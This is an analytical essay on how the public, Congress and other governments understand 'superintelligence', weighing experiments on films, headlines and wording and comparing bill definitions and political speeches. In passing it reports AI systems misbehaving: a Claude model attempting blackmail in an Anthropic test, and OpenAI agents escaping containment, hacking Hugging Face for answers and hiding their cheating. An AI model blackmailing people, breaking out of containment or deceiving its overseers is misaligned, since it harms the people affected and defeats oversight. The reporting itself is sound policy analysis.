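Much of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Mills reports that supporters of handing decisions to AI point to self-driving cars, which could be safer than human drivers but able to do almost nothing else. Autonomous weapons don't need to outperform people in virtually all domains either. People already have to decide which tasks to automate, but by putting these examples in a story about superintelligence, Axios made that look like a question of whether a vastly superior mind should rule humanity.

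## Experiments on films, headlines and wording

Many of people's ideas about AI also appear in films and news reports, but this doesn't prove that people learned them there. Film-makers and journalists may be repeating what their audiences already believe, and people who worry about AI may choose to watch and read more about it. Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers randomly assign people to see a particular film, headline or wording. If the groups are large enough, they should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their answers probably comes from what they saw. Most of the relevant experiments are about AI in general, robots or autonomous weapons, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people understand superintelligence.

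### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. In a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction has this effect. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they had these stories in mind when they answered the questions about weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

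Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the heaviest viewers. The article doesn't give the size of these effects.

The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation, since people chose what to watch. Someone who already distrusts military technology may enjoy *The Terminator* for that reason. The effect of the reminder on heavy viewers is better evidence of a cause, although testing several subgroups makes it more likely that an effect will appear in one of them by chance.

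Reminding people of a film is also very different from showing it to them. If *The Terminator* had frightened a whole generation in the 1980s, those people would be in both halves of the sample, and the experiment would not detect the effect. Young and Carpenter therefore have good evidence that mentioning science fiction doesn't immediately change most people's opinions, but much less evidence about how decades of watching it may have affected those opinions.

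Carpenter had already found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether she used its name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", or described it as a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons, not the label. But some people may already picture a killer robot when they read "fully autonomous weapons", in which case the label would add nothing. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, wrote in the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that public support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary.

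### Showing people a film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students one of two films. In the final sample of 56 students, 29 watched *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his care robot, and 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a would-be time traveller, in which robots play no part. Afterwards, the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for elderly people, using statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people".

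On a five-point scale, the students who had seen the robot film scored one point higher, and the difference was still 0.97 points about two weeks later. With so few students, the true effect could be from about half a point to a point and a half, but even half a point is substantial.

This is one of the few experiments to measure something close to what people understand by a technology. However, the scale measured how clear the students felt their idea was, not whether it was accurate. A film about a robot helping an old man naturally makes it easier to name chores for such a robot, but a film about Skynet could leave someone with an equally clear but mistaken idea of superintelligence. A documentary might have worked just as well, so the effect may have little to do with fiction.

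The film made no significant difference to whether students would use a care robot, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea of the robots made students feel that the robots suited their values, which made them more willing to use one. But only the film was randomly assigned, so students who found the robots more appealing may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

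Fiction can also change political attitudes. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical action. The experiments were not about AI, but they weaken the argument that audiences ignore what they see in fiction.

In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked people whether science fiction had influenced their views of AI. Of the 121 people who completed the online survey in early 2023, 113 reported at least some influence, including 16 who chose "extremely influenced". The researchers conclude that science fiction has a modest effect on how people see AI.

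The survey can't establish this, because it had no comparison group and people are poor judges of where their beliefs come from. They may credit a film they remember vividly, such as *2001*, with an idea they got from a newspaper, or forget the childhood cartoons where they picked it up. The sample was also unusual. Santos and colleagues recruited first on Reddit forums about science fiction and AI, then through their own contacts, and about a third of the respondents had doctorates. A larger survey that they cite, with 1,222 responses, found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI, but this is also a correlation, and the influence could run in either direction.

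### Two frames for one article

*From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis (Obozintsev, 2018), tested two common news frames on 176 students at an American university. The "social progress" frame presents a technology as a way to improve people's lives, and the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as something that could get out of hand. Obozintsev edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions into four versions, with one frame, the other, both or neither, and gave each student one at random.

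The students then rated their hope, enthusiasm, worry and fear, and answered questions about AI's safety and its effects on society. The only significant result was that the two frames together raised hope and enthusiasm, which neither did alone. Based on the published statistics, this interaction explains about 3% of the variation in those ratings.

Obozintsev suggests that readers trusted the good news more when the article also admitted the dangers. That is possible, but the result may well be due to chance. The thesis reports 36 tests, covering the effects of the first frame, the second frame and their interaction on each of 12 outcomes. At the usual threshold, about two would be significant by chance even if the articles had no effect. Obozintsev also did not check that the students had read the article, so the study could have missed a weak effect.

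Students answered an open question, "When you hear or read about A.I. what do you think of?" Their answers showed no clear pattern by which version of the article they had read. Most described a threat to humanity, such as "Robot apocalypse" or "Skynet / The Terminator movies".

The negative version of the article warned about insurers raising fees for depressed customers and employers monitoring bored staff. It is unlikely to have suggested a robot apocalypse, so the students probably already had these associations. But they had just rated how worried and afraid they felt, which may have brought frightening examples to mind. Obozintsev thinks the associations probably came from films and earlier news. The experiment can't confirm this because it randomly assigned the articles but not the films and news students had already seen.

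### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Academics and other specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence and existential risk may distract the public from more pressing problems. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and the rest in the UK (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

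Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content, not style. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

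| Effect of existential-risk headlines on | Scale | First measurement | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were clearly significant. The headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was small, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point.

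The only evidence of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the last row, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the third study. Judging by that study's figures, any real drop was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. People in all groups of the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. But people can rate two problems highly without choosing between them, while a government or charity must divide limited money and staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Someone who saw such headlines every day for a year might also react differently from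 someone who saw five once.

### Human-like language

Journalists often write that AI "thinks" or "decides", and critics argue that this misleads people about what AI is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans recruited through Prolific. In the main experiment, 718 of them read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. The researchers edited real articles into two versions, one with human-like language and one with neutral language. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

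Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared the changes:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{human-like}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{neutral}}$$

The subtraction removes any change that both groups would have shown anyway, such as one caused by a harder second set of questions. The researchers then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether people will lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

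A single reading of human-like language therefore seems to make little difference to people's opinions of AI. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure might have a larger effect. Everyone in the study had presumably been reading about AI that "thinks" for years, and eight pages of neutral prose may not be enough to undo the effect. The questions also don't show whether the human-like version made anyone more likely to believe that AI has a mind.

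A fifth group of 97 people read articles about severe risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, which measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. They also became less confident in safety testing. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive.

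For this group, the researchers compared people only with their own earlier answers, which is the first bracket of the formula without the second. This matters for the result on safety testing because the questions before and after were different. If people tended to answer the later questions less confidently, scores would have fallen whatever they had read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. The other four groups also answered these surveys, and Hou and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could compare this group with the others.

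The severe-risk group also used more human-like language when describing a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, is slightly lower than one they call weak elsewhere in the paper.

### A book talk at Harvard

Headlines and short articles give people little chance to follow an argument. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at an event of about an hour at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

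About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose by about 6 percentage points. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

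| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, so the results may not apply to other people. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. People who disliked the book's title probably did not attend, and they might have been harder to persuade.

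The study also had no control group. This matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else could have changed people's minds within an hour. If people had answered carelessly the second time, about as many should have lowered their estimates as raised them, so the event probably caused the shift. The survey can't show which part of the event was responsible. People may have found the arguments convincing, or felt that they ought to give a higher number after listening to a speaker who wanted one. The survey's anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

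The pattern by familiarity makes sense, since newcomers had more to learn. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and hearing several surprising arguments might have led people to rate their earlier knowledge lower. The "expert" row is also weak evidence because it is based on two people.

### Whether extinction messages make people act

Changing someone's estimate of a risk doesn't necessarily make them act on it. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, led a paper called *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In it, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their reasons are psychological: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues also think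 that films such as *The Terminator* make an AI takeover seem like a blockbuster plot and not a subject for serious policy.

In October 2025, the foundation tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. For each question, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and weakest reasons to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

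This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all of them would persuade people to act. It also relies on what people say would move them, without counting actual signatures or letters. Because each theme had only three messages, a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, and a badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score too.

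The psychological explanation is less certain than the ranking, because Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk. An aversion to thinking about death also can't fully explain the ranking, since they attribute some of the public's interest in AI and children to news about teenage suicides. The third mechanism fits better, because parents can easily relate those deaths to their own families.

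These results are compatible with the experiments in which warnings changed people's views, because a reader can come to think extinction more likely and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs than one about extinction. The evidence doesn't show that extinction messages mobilise no one, especially since many people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which mentions extinction.

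### From attitudes to meanings

| Causal claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The words "killer robots" turn people against autonomous weapons | Two wording tests found no such effect |
| A film can give people a clearer idea of a kind of robot | Supported by one small experiment |
| Films taught the public what it believes about superintelligence | Untested |
| Extinction headlines make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe | Supported, but the effect is small |
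| Extinction headlines make people dismiss present harms | No consistent evidence in individuals |
| One reading of human-like language changes opinions of AI | Little or no effect |
| Extinction messages motivate people less than messages about jobs | Supported by what people say, not by what they do |

Critics of Hollywood make the third claim most often. It is also the hardest to test, because almost everyone has seen some of the films or heard about them, so researchers can't easily find a comparison group.

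Most of these studies also measured attitudes, such as worry, support or estimates of risk, which can change even when people's understanding of a word does not. Someone at Harvard whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% may have become more pessimistic about the machine they already imagined, or may have learned during the talk what Soares meant by superintelligence and given an estimate for a different machine. The survey would record both the same way.

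An experiment that compared "superintelligence" with "AGI" or "smarter-than-human AI" would test more directly what people think the word means, but a published one is hard to find. Researchers could show each term to a random third of a sample, ask people to describe such a machine, and count how many mention consciousness, a body or hostility. If "superintelligence" led many more people to mention these traits than "smarter-than-human AI" did, the word itself would be contributing to the misunderstanding. If all three terms produced the same answers, people would probably be reacting to the idea of a very capable machine, and changing the term would do little to correct their misconceptions.

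## How politicians and bills use the word

Records of hearings, speeches and bills show what politicians were willing to call superintelligence in public, and the bills also show how they would define it in law. These records are weaker evidence of what politicians privately believe. Someone who calls superintelligence a threat to humanity at a hearing may believe it or may just be repeating a witness.

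### Films in Washington

In October 2023, the Associated Press reported that President Joe Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a self-aware AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden and said that if the president had not been concerned before, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

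Few accounts link a film to a politician's opinions so directly, but Reed's remark suggests that Biden was already worried. Reed said Biden had also seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The executive order on AI that Biden signed that month covered safety tests, fraud, privacy and discrimination, much of which has more to do with cloned voices than with the Entity.

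In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played what he called a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement and described the figures in it as a "rogue AI army". The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary based on the video of the hearing, complains that the clip was not from *The Matrix*. It showed an army of Agent Smiths, and Smith copies himself only in the sequels, so it probably came from one of those. By then Smith has broken away from the machines, which took control from humans long before.

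The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, took the clip as a sign that Krishnamoorthi considered a machine uprising a literal possibility. That may be right, but Krishnamoorthi might have chosen the clip to hold the room's attention during a short statement. He might have had the same reason for including a video of Chinese robot dogs and a story about a chatbot that encouraged a child to murder his parents.

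After the clip, Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, a proposal that had little to do with the film. It would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. This treats AGI as something that can obey or break a law, but not as something that hates people. As thezvi points out, nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI would meet either requirement.

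Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, used the term "ASI" later in the hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes her calling it "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She attributed this view to the testimony of Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. She then asked whether a country that lost control of its systems could create "an independent AGI or ASI actor" that the whole world would have to deal with. Tokuda seems to have meant something like a new foreign power. Independence is not part of most researchers' definitions, and she did not distinguish ASI from AGI. Her question used up her time, so the witnesses could not explain the difference.

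Other members used the term for a prize. Representative Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach ASI would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. This assumes that the country that built ASI would control it, which Tokuda doubted. At the start, Beall had tried to distinguish the ordinary race for economic and military advantage from the race to superintelligence, which thezvi summarises as one that everyone loses by default, whoever gets there first.

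Several of the better questions at the hearing weren't based on films. Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic test in which the Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer, and Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. So although a senior member thought a science fiction clip would help colleagues take superintelligence seriously, the hearing doesn't show that Congress gets its idea of superintelligence from science fiction.

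### A definition with danger built in

Three months later, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defines artificial superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, as published by the U.S. Congress, uses the term for AI that has all of three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
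- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get round human control, which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The second characteristic is similar to the researchers' definitions but much easier to meet. It uses "most" where Bostrom uses "virtually all", and a system can meet it by matching people without exceeding them. A system that equalled the median worker at most tasks would meet it, although Genewein and colleagues would call that system AGI.

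The other two characteristics are additions that exclude some machines that researchers would call superintelligent. A system that outperformed the best groups of experts at everything, but only answered questions and could not alter itself, would be a superintelligence by almost any research definition but not under this bill. An agent that was only as capable as an ordinary office worker, but could run unsupervised for weeks and retrain itself, might well qualify under the bill, though Bostrom's definition would exclude it.

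The third characteristic also makes danger part of the definition, so under this bill a safe system would not count as a superintelligence, however capable it was. In practice the requirement may exclude few systems, because it contains both "potentially" and "plausibly", and it would be hard to prove that a very capable agent could not plausibly escape control.

This definition matters little, because the bill would not ban ASI. It would require developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The definition affects only what the department must study and report, such as whether the tested systems could reach ASI and how the government might prevent or manage that, with nationalisation among the options. If an official misjudged whether a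 system was close to ASI, the report would be misleading, but the mistake would not lead to criminal punishment.

Companies have also struggled to define these terms in legal documents. In the same week as the House hearing, Transformer reported that contract talks between Microsoft and OpenAI were stuck on the definition of AGI, and that they were considering replacing AGI with ASI. If ASI is further away than AGI, the change would only postpone the dispute.

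### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that month that bills in both the US and the UK sought to ban the technology. The US sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), describes the target as "machines humans cannot control".

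Sanders and Casar give a longer definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released before the bill's text. They count a system as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. It meets the first if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It meets the second if it is able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

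When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, news reports described its first test more strictly. An Associated Press story, published as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), refers to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses the phrase "exceeds human cognition across domains". The sponsors may have dropped the word "match", or both reporters may have left it out. Reporters often shorten definitions of superintelligence, as they did with the Statement on Superintelligence.

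| | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar, as reported on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | "Most domains or tasks" | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Across domains" |
| Comparison group | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| Margin | None, since matching is enough | None, since matching is enough | Any lead |
| Also required | Autonomy, and self-modification that could escape control | Nothing | Nothing |
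| Another way to qualify | None | Ability to disempower humanity | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Consequence | Testing and reports | Prohibition | Prohibition |

None of the three versions specifies which humans a machine has to match or beat. This matters most for the summary, because a "broad range" of tasks could be far fewer than most tasks. Today's chatbots can already translate, write software and answer exam questions about as well as many people who do these things for a living. A prosecutor could argue that these tasks are a broad range, and that companies have therefore been selling superintelligence for years.

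The second test doesn't mention breadth. A system as narrow as a superhuman Go engine might satisfy it if its one skill were designing and releasing a deadly virus. The test also excludes a harmless superintelligence with limited ability to act, though the first test could still cover such a machine. Some of the bill's supporters use the word more neutrally. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, treats danger as a possible result of building superintelligence, not as part of its definition. He told the Associated Press that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

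Sanders's own explanation of superintelligence combines intelligence with independence. In the Associated Press interview, he asked whether people really want a superintelligence that, once it is smarter than humans, "could act independently of human control". He also told reporters, according to Roll Call, that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and could endanger democracy and the financial system. A system far weaker than a superintelligence could do several of these things. The other half of the bill is better suited to those risks, since it would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

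### Whether the ban would cover today's AI

The bill also prohibits systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected to this part in November. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. Reason and Roll Call between them describe these:

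- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Reason's main evidence that current AI already qualifies is a September press release in which the bill's sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, Reason argues, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now.

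A court, though, would look at the systems themselves rather than a press release. The best-documented test case is an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. On a plain reading, those agents displayed two of the traits, hacking and deceiving humans, either of which would be enough.

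The first trait is harder to judge. In early November, the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for more than half of the increase, so the rate without it would be below 1.5. By this rough calculation, AI makes progress at least a third faster. It is unclear whether a court would count a third as "greatly". Reason replies that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. But the bill refers to automating "the process" of research, which could mean all of it, from choosing a question to interpreting the result, and that is much harder than automating a few steps.

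Reason is therefore probably right that the ban would cover some of today's most capable systems. The second half of its headline, "for what tomorrow's AI might do", is less fair, because the attack on Hugging Face had already happened and Sanders cited it when he announced the bill. The headline's phrase "today's AI" is also too broad, because it includes weather models and software that reads X-rays, and most such programs have none of the listed traits.

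Some simple programs might be illegal, depending on how courts read the list of traits. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, but it has no prospect of becoming a superintelligence. It could be illegal if having a listed trait is enough, but would be legal if prosecutors also had to show that the trait could lead to superintelligence in that system. Violations could bring up to twenty years in prison, and according to *Reason*, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

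The sponsors had partly answered Reason's objection before it was published. Casar said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". This answers anyone who thinks the bill would ban AI altogether, but not the narrower claim about the leading companies' current models. The sponsors' summary answers that claim better, because it says the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as unauthorised cyberattacks, and reserves destruction for superintelligence itself. A company might then be able to keep a model by removing the dangerous capability, if engineers know how to do that and if merely possessing the model in the meantime is not already a crime.

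Sanders and Casar might also reply that they intend to stop today's most advanced systems. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let companies that admit they are losing control "make these products even more advanced". A law that covered only machines far better than everyone at nearly everything would not apply until someone had built one, when it might be too late to enforce. Governments restrict enriched uranium as well as finished bombs for the same reason, and the sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

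This is a reasonable argument for banning precursors, but it makes the bill harder for the public to understand. The bill's title mentions only "superintelligence", while the first systems it affected would not be superintelligent under the research definitions. A voter who tells a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal may not have those systems in mind.

Casar has since suggested something narrower. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject might attract Republicans. Such a bill would target one process instead of a level of ability, but it would still need a definition. Reason points out that the September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

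Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach" to legislation.

### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026), an AFP report, quotes him saying the new name "sounds much better" and is "much more accurate". His reason, according to Roll Call, was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

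Trump seems to have taken "artificial" to mean fake, as in artificial flowers. Researchers use it to mean made by people, and take no position on whether the intelligence is real. For them, "artificial" describes where an intelligence comes from, and "super" describes how capable it is. Replacing "artificial" with "super" would leave no term for an AI of ordinary ability.

Trump's own sentences show that he was using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI, not to describe a more advanced kind of machine. He said "Whoever wins AI, you have to remember this", then started again with "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also still used "artificial intelligence" when he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control it. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, could not find an official transcript that day and notes that outlets' transcriptions differ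 in places. Small differences in wording would not change the conclusion, though, because several outlets independently reported the renaming.

AFP grouped the renaming of AI as "super intelligence" with Trump's other renamings, such as the "Gulf of America". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that an executive order directed the executive branch to use the new term. Existing laws and bills define AI much more widely than most people would expect. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, for instance, includes software that makes recommendations, so a program that suggests films could count as super intelligence under the new term.

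The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is therefore a task force on AI in general, though someone who knew the research definitions could easily think it was set up to deal with machines that far surpass people. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump described the technology as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet but did not say what powers the force would have.

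Three weeks earlier, on 14 September, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The remark is consistent with a task force named after superintelligence, because he seems to see AI as an enormously powerful tool and a prize for the country that leads in it. Someone can believe that and still dismiss the idea that AI will turn on its makers. At the UN he summed up the critics as claiming "that robots are going to attack us". Many of them worry more about a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal, which could do harm without robots or an attack.

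The renaming will also make it harder to learn what people mean by the word. Any count of "super intelligence" in the news will now include stories about ordinary federal AI policy, and a survey that leaves the word undefined may get answers about AI in general. The renaming can also confuse negotiations, because anyone who uses the word as Trump does would take a proposal to ban superintelligence as a proposal to ban AI. Sanders proposed such a ban in the week of the UN speech, when he urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits to AI.

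### Burnham's line

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, gave a very different speech on 30 November. According to the text his office published, he called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon reach a tipping point after which it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

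Burnham's tipping point is close to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. It concerns how AI would develop and who would direct it, rather than how far AI has to exceed human ability. An AI could start to improve itself while still worse than people at many tasks. Burnham's concern is therefore closer to Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement than to a ban on everything that meets Bostrom's definition.

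Burnham and Trump disagree about what governments should do, but they are also talking about different things. Trump's term covers all AI, including programs used for decades, while Burnham is warning about a change he thinks may be approaching. Someone could agree with Trump that most AI needs encouragement and with Burnham that people should never let it develop without human involvement. Their main dispute is over whether the danger Burnham describes is serious enough for governments to agree binding limits. At the UN, Trump rejected international control of the technology altogether.

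Human control is easier for politicians to explain than superintelligence, and it doesn't require measuring a machine against all human experts, but it is also imprecise. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. By that standard, people have already lost control of AI many times, including at Hugging Face. Burnham presumably means something much more serious and lasting.

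### What national security practitioners expect

Politicians have voters to persuade when they give speeches and write bills. To find out what the officials behind national security policy think, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the main results from speakers' remarks at the survey's online launch. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council, and 93% had worked on AI policy. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, said her organisation had found such people very hard to reach.

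Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs IST's policy work on AI security, said perhaps the most important result was that most respondents expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years, with artificial superintelligence "following closely behind". They expect AGI far sooner than the median expert on the LEAP panel, who expects it in 2050 if it comes this century. Their timeline is closer to what the American public guessed in the 2023 AIMS survey, two years for AGI and five for superintelligence.

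The forecast is hard to interpret because Mauro's article defines neither AGI nor ASI. If the respondents were thinking of a machine that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, "closely behind" implies that they expect extremely rapid progress after AGI, perhaps through an intelligence explosion. If they were thinking of something like Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, hardly any progress would be necessary, because an AGI already matches people at most tasks and would need only enough autonomy and some ability to modify itself to qualify. The respondents may have had that definition in mind, since people who work on policy are more likely than most to have read the bill.

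The findings about control have a similar problem. Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That might mean a superintelligence that nobody could stop, an autonomous drone, or an agent that briefly ignored its instructions. More than half also judged the risk of humans losing control and causing a catastrophe to be "at or above" the level they consider acceptable. That group includes people who put the risk exactly at an acceptable level, so the result doesn't show that a majority find the risk unacceptable.

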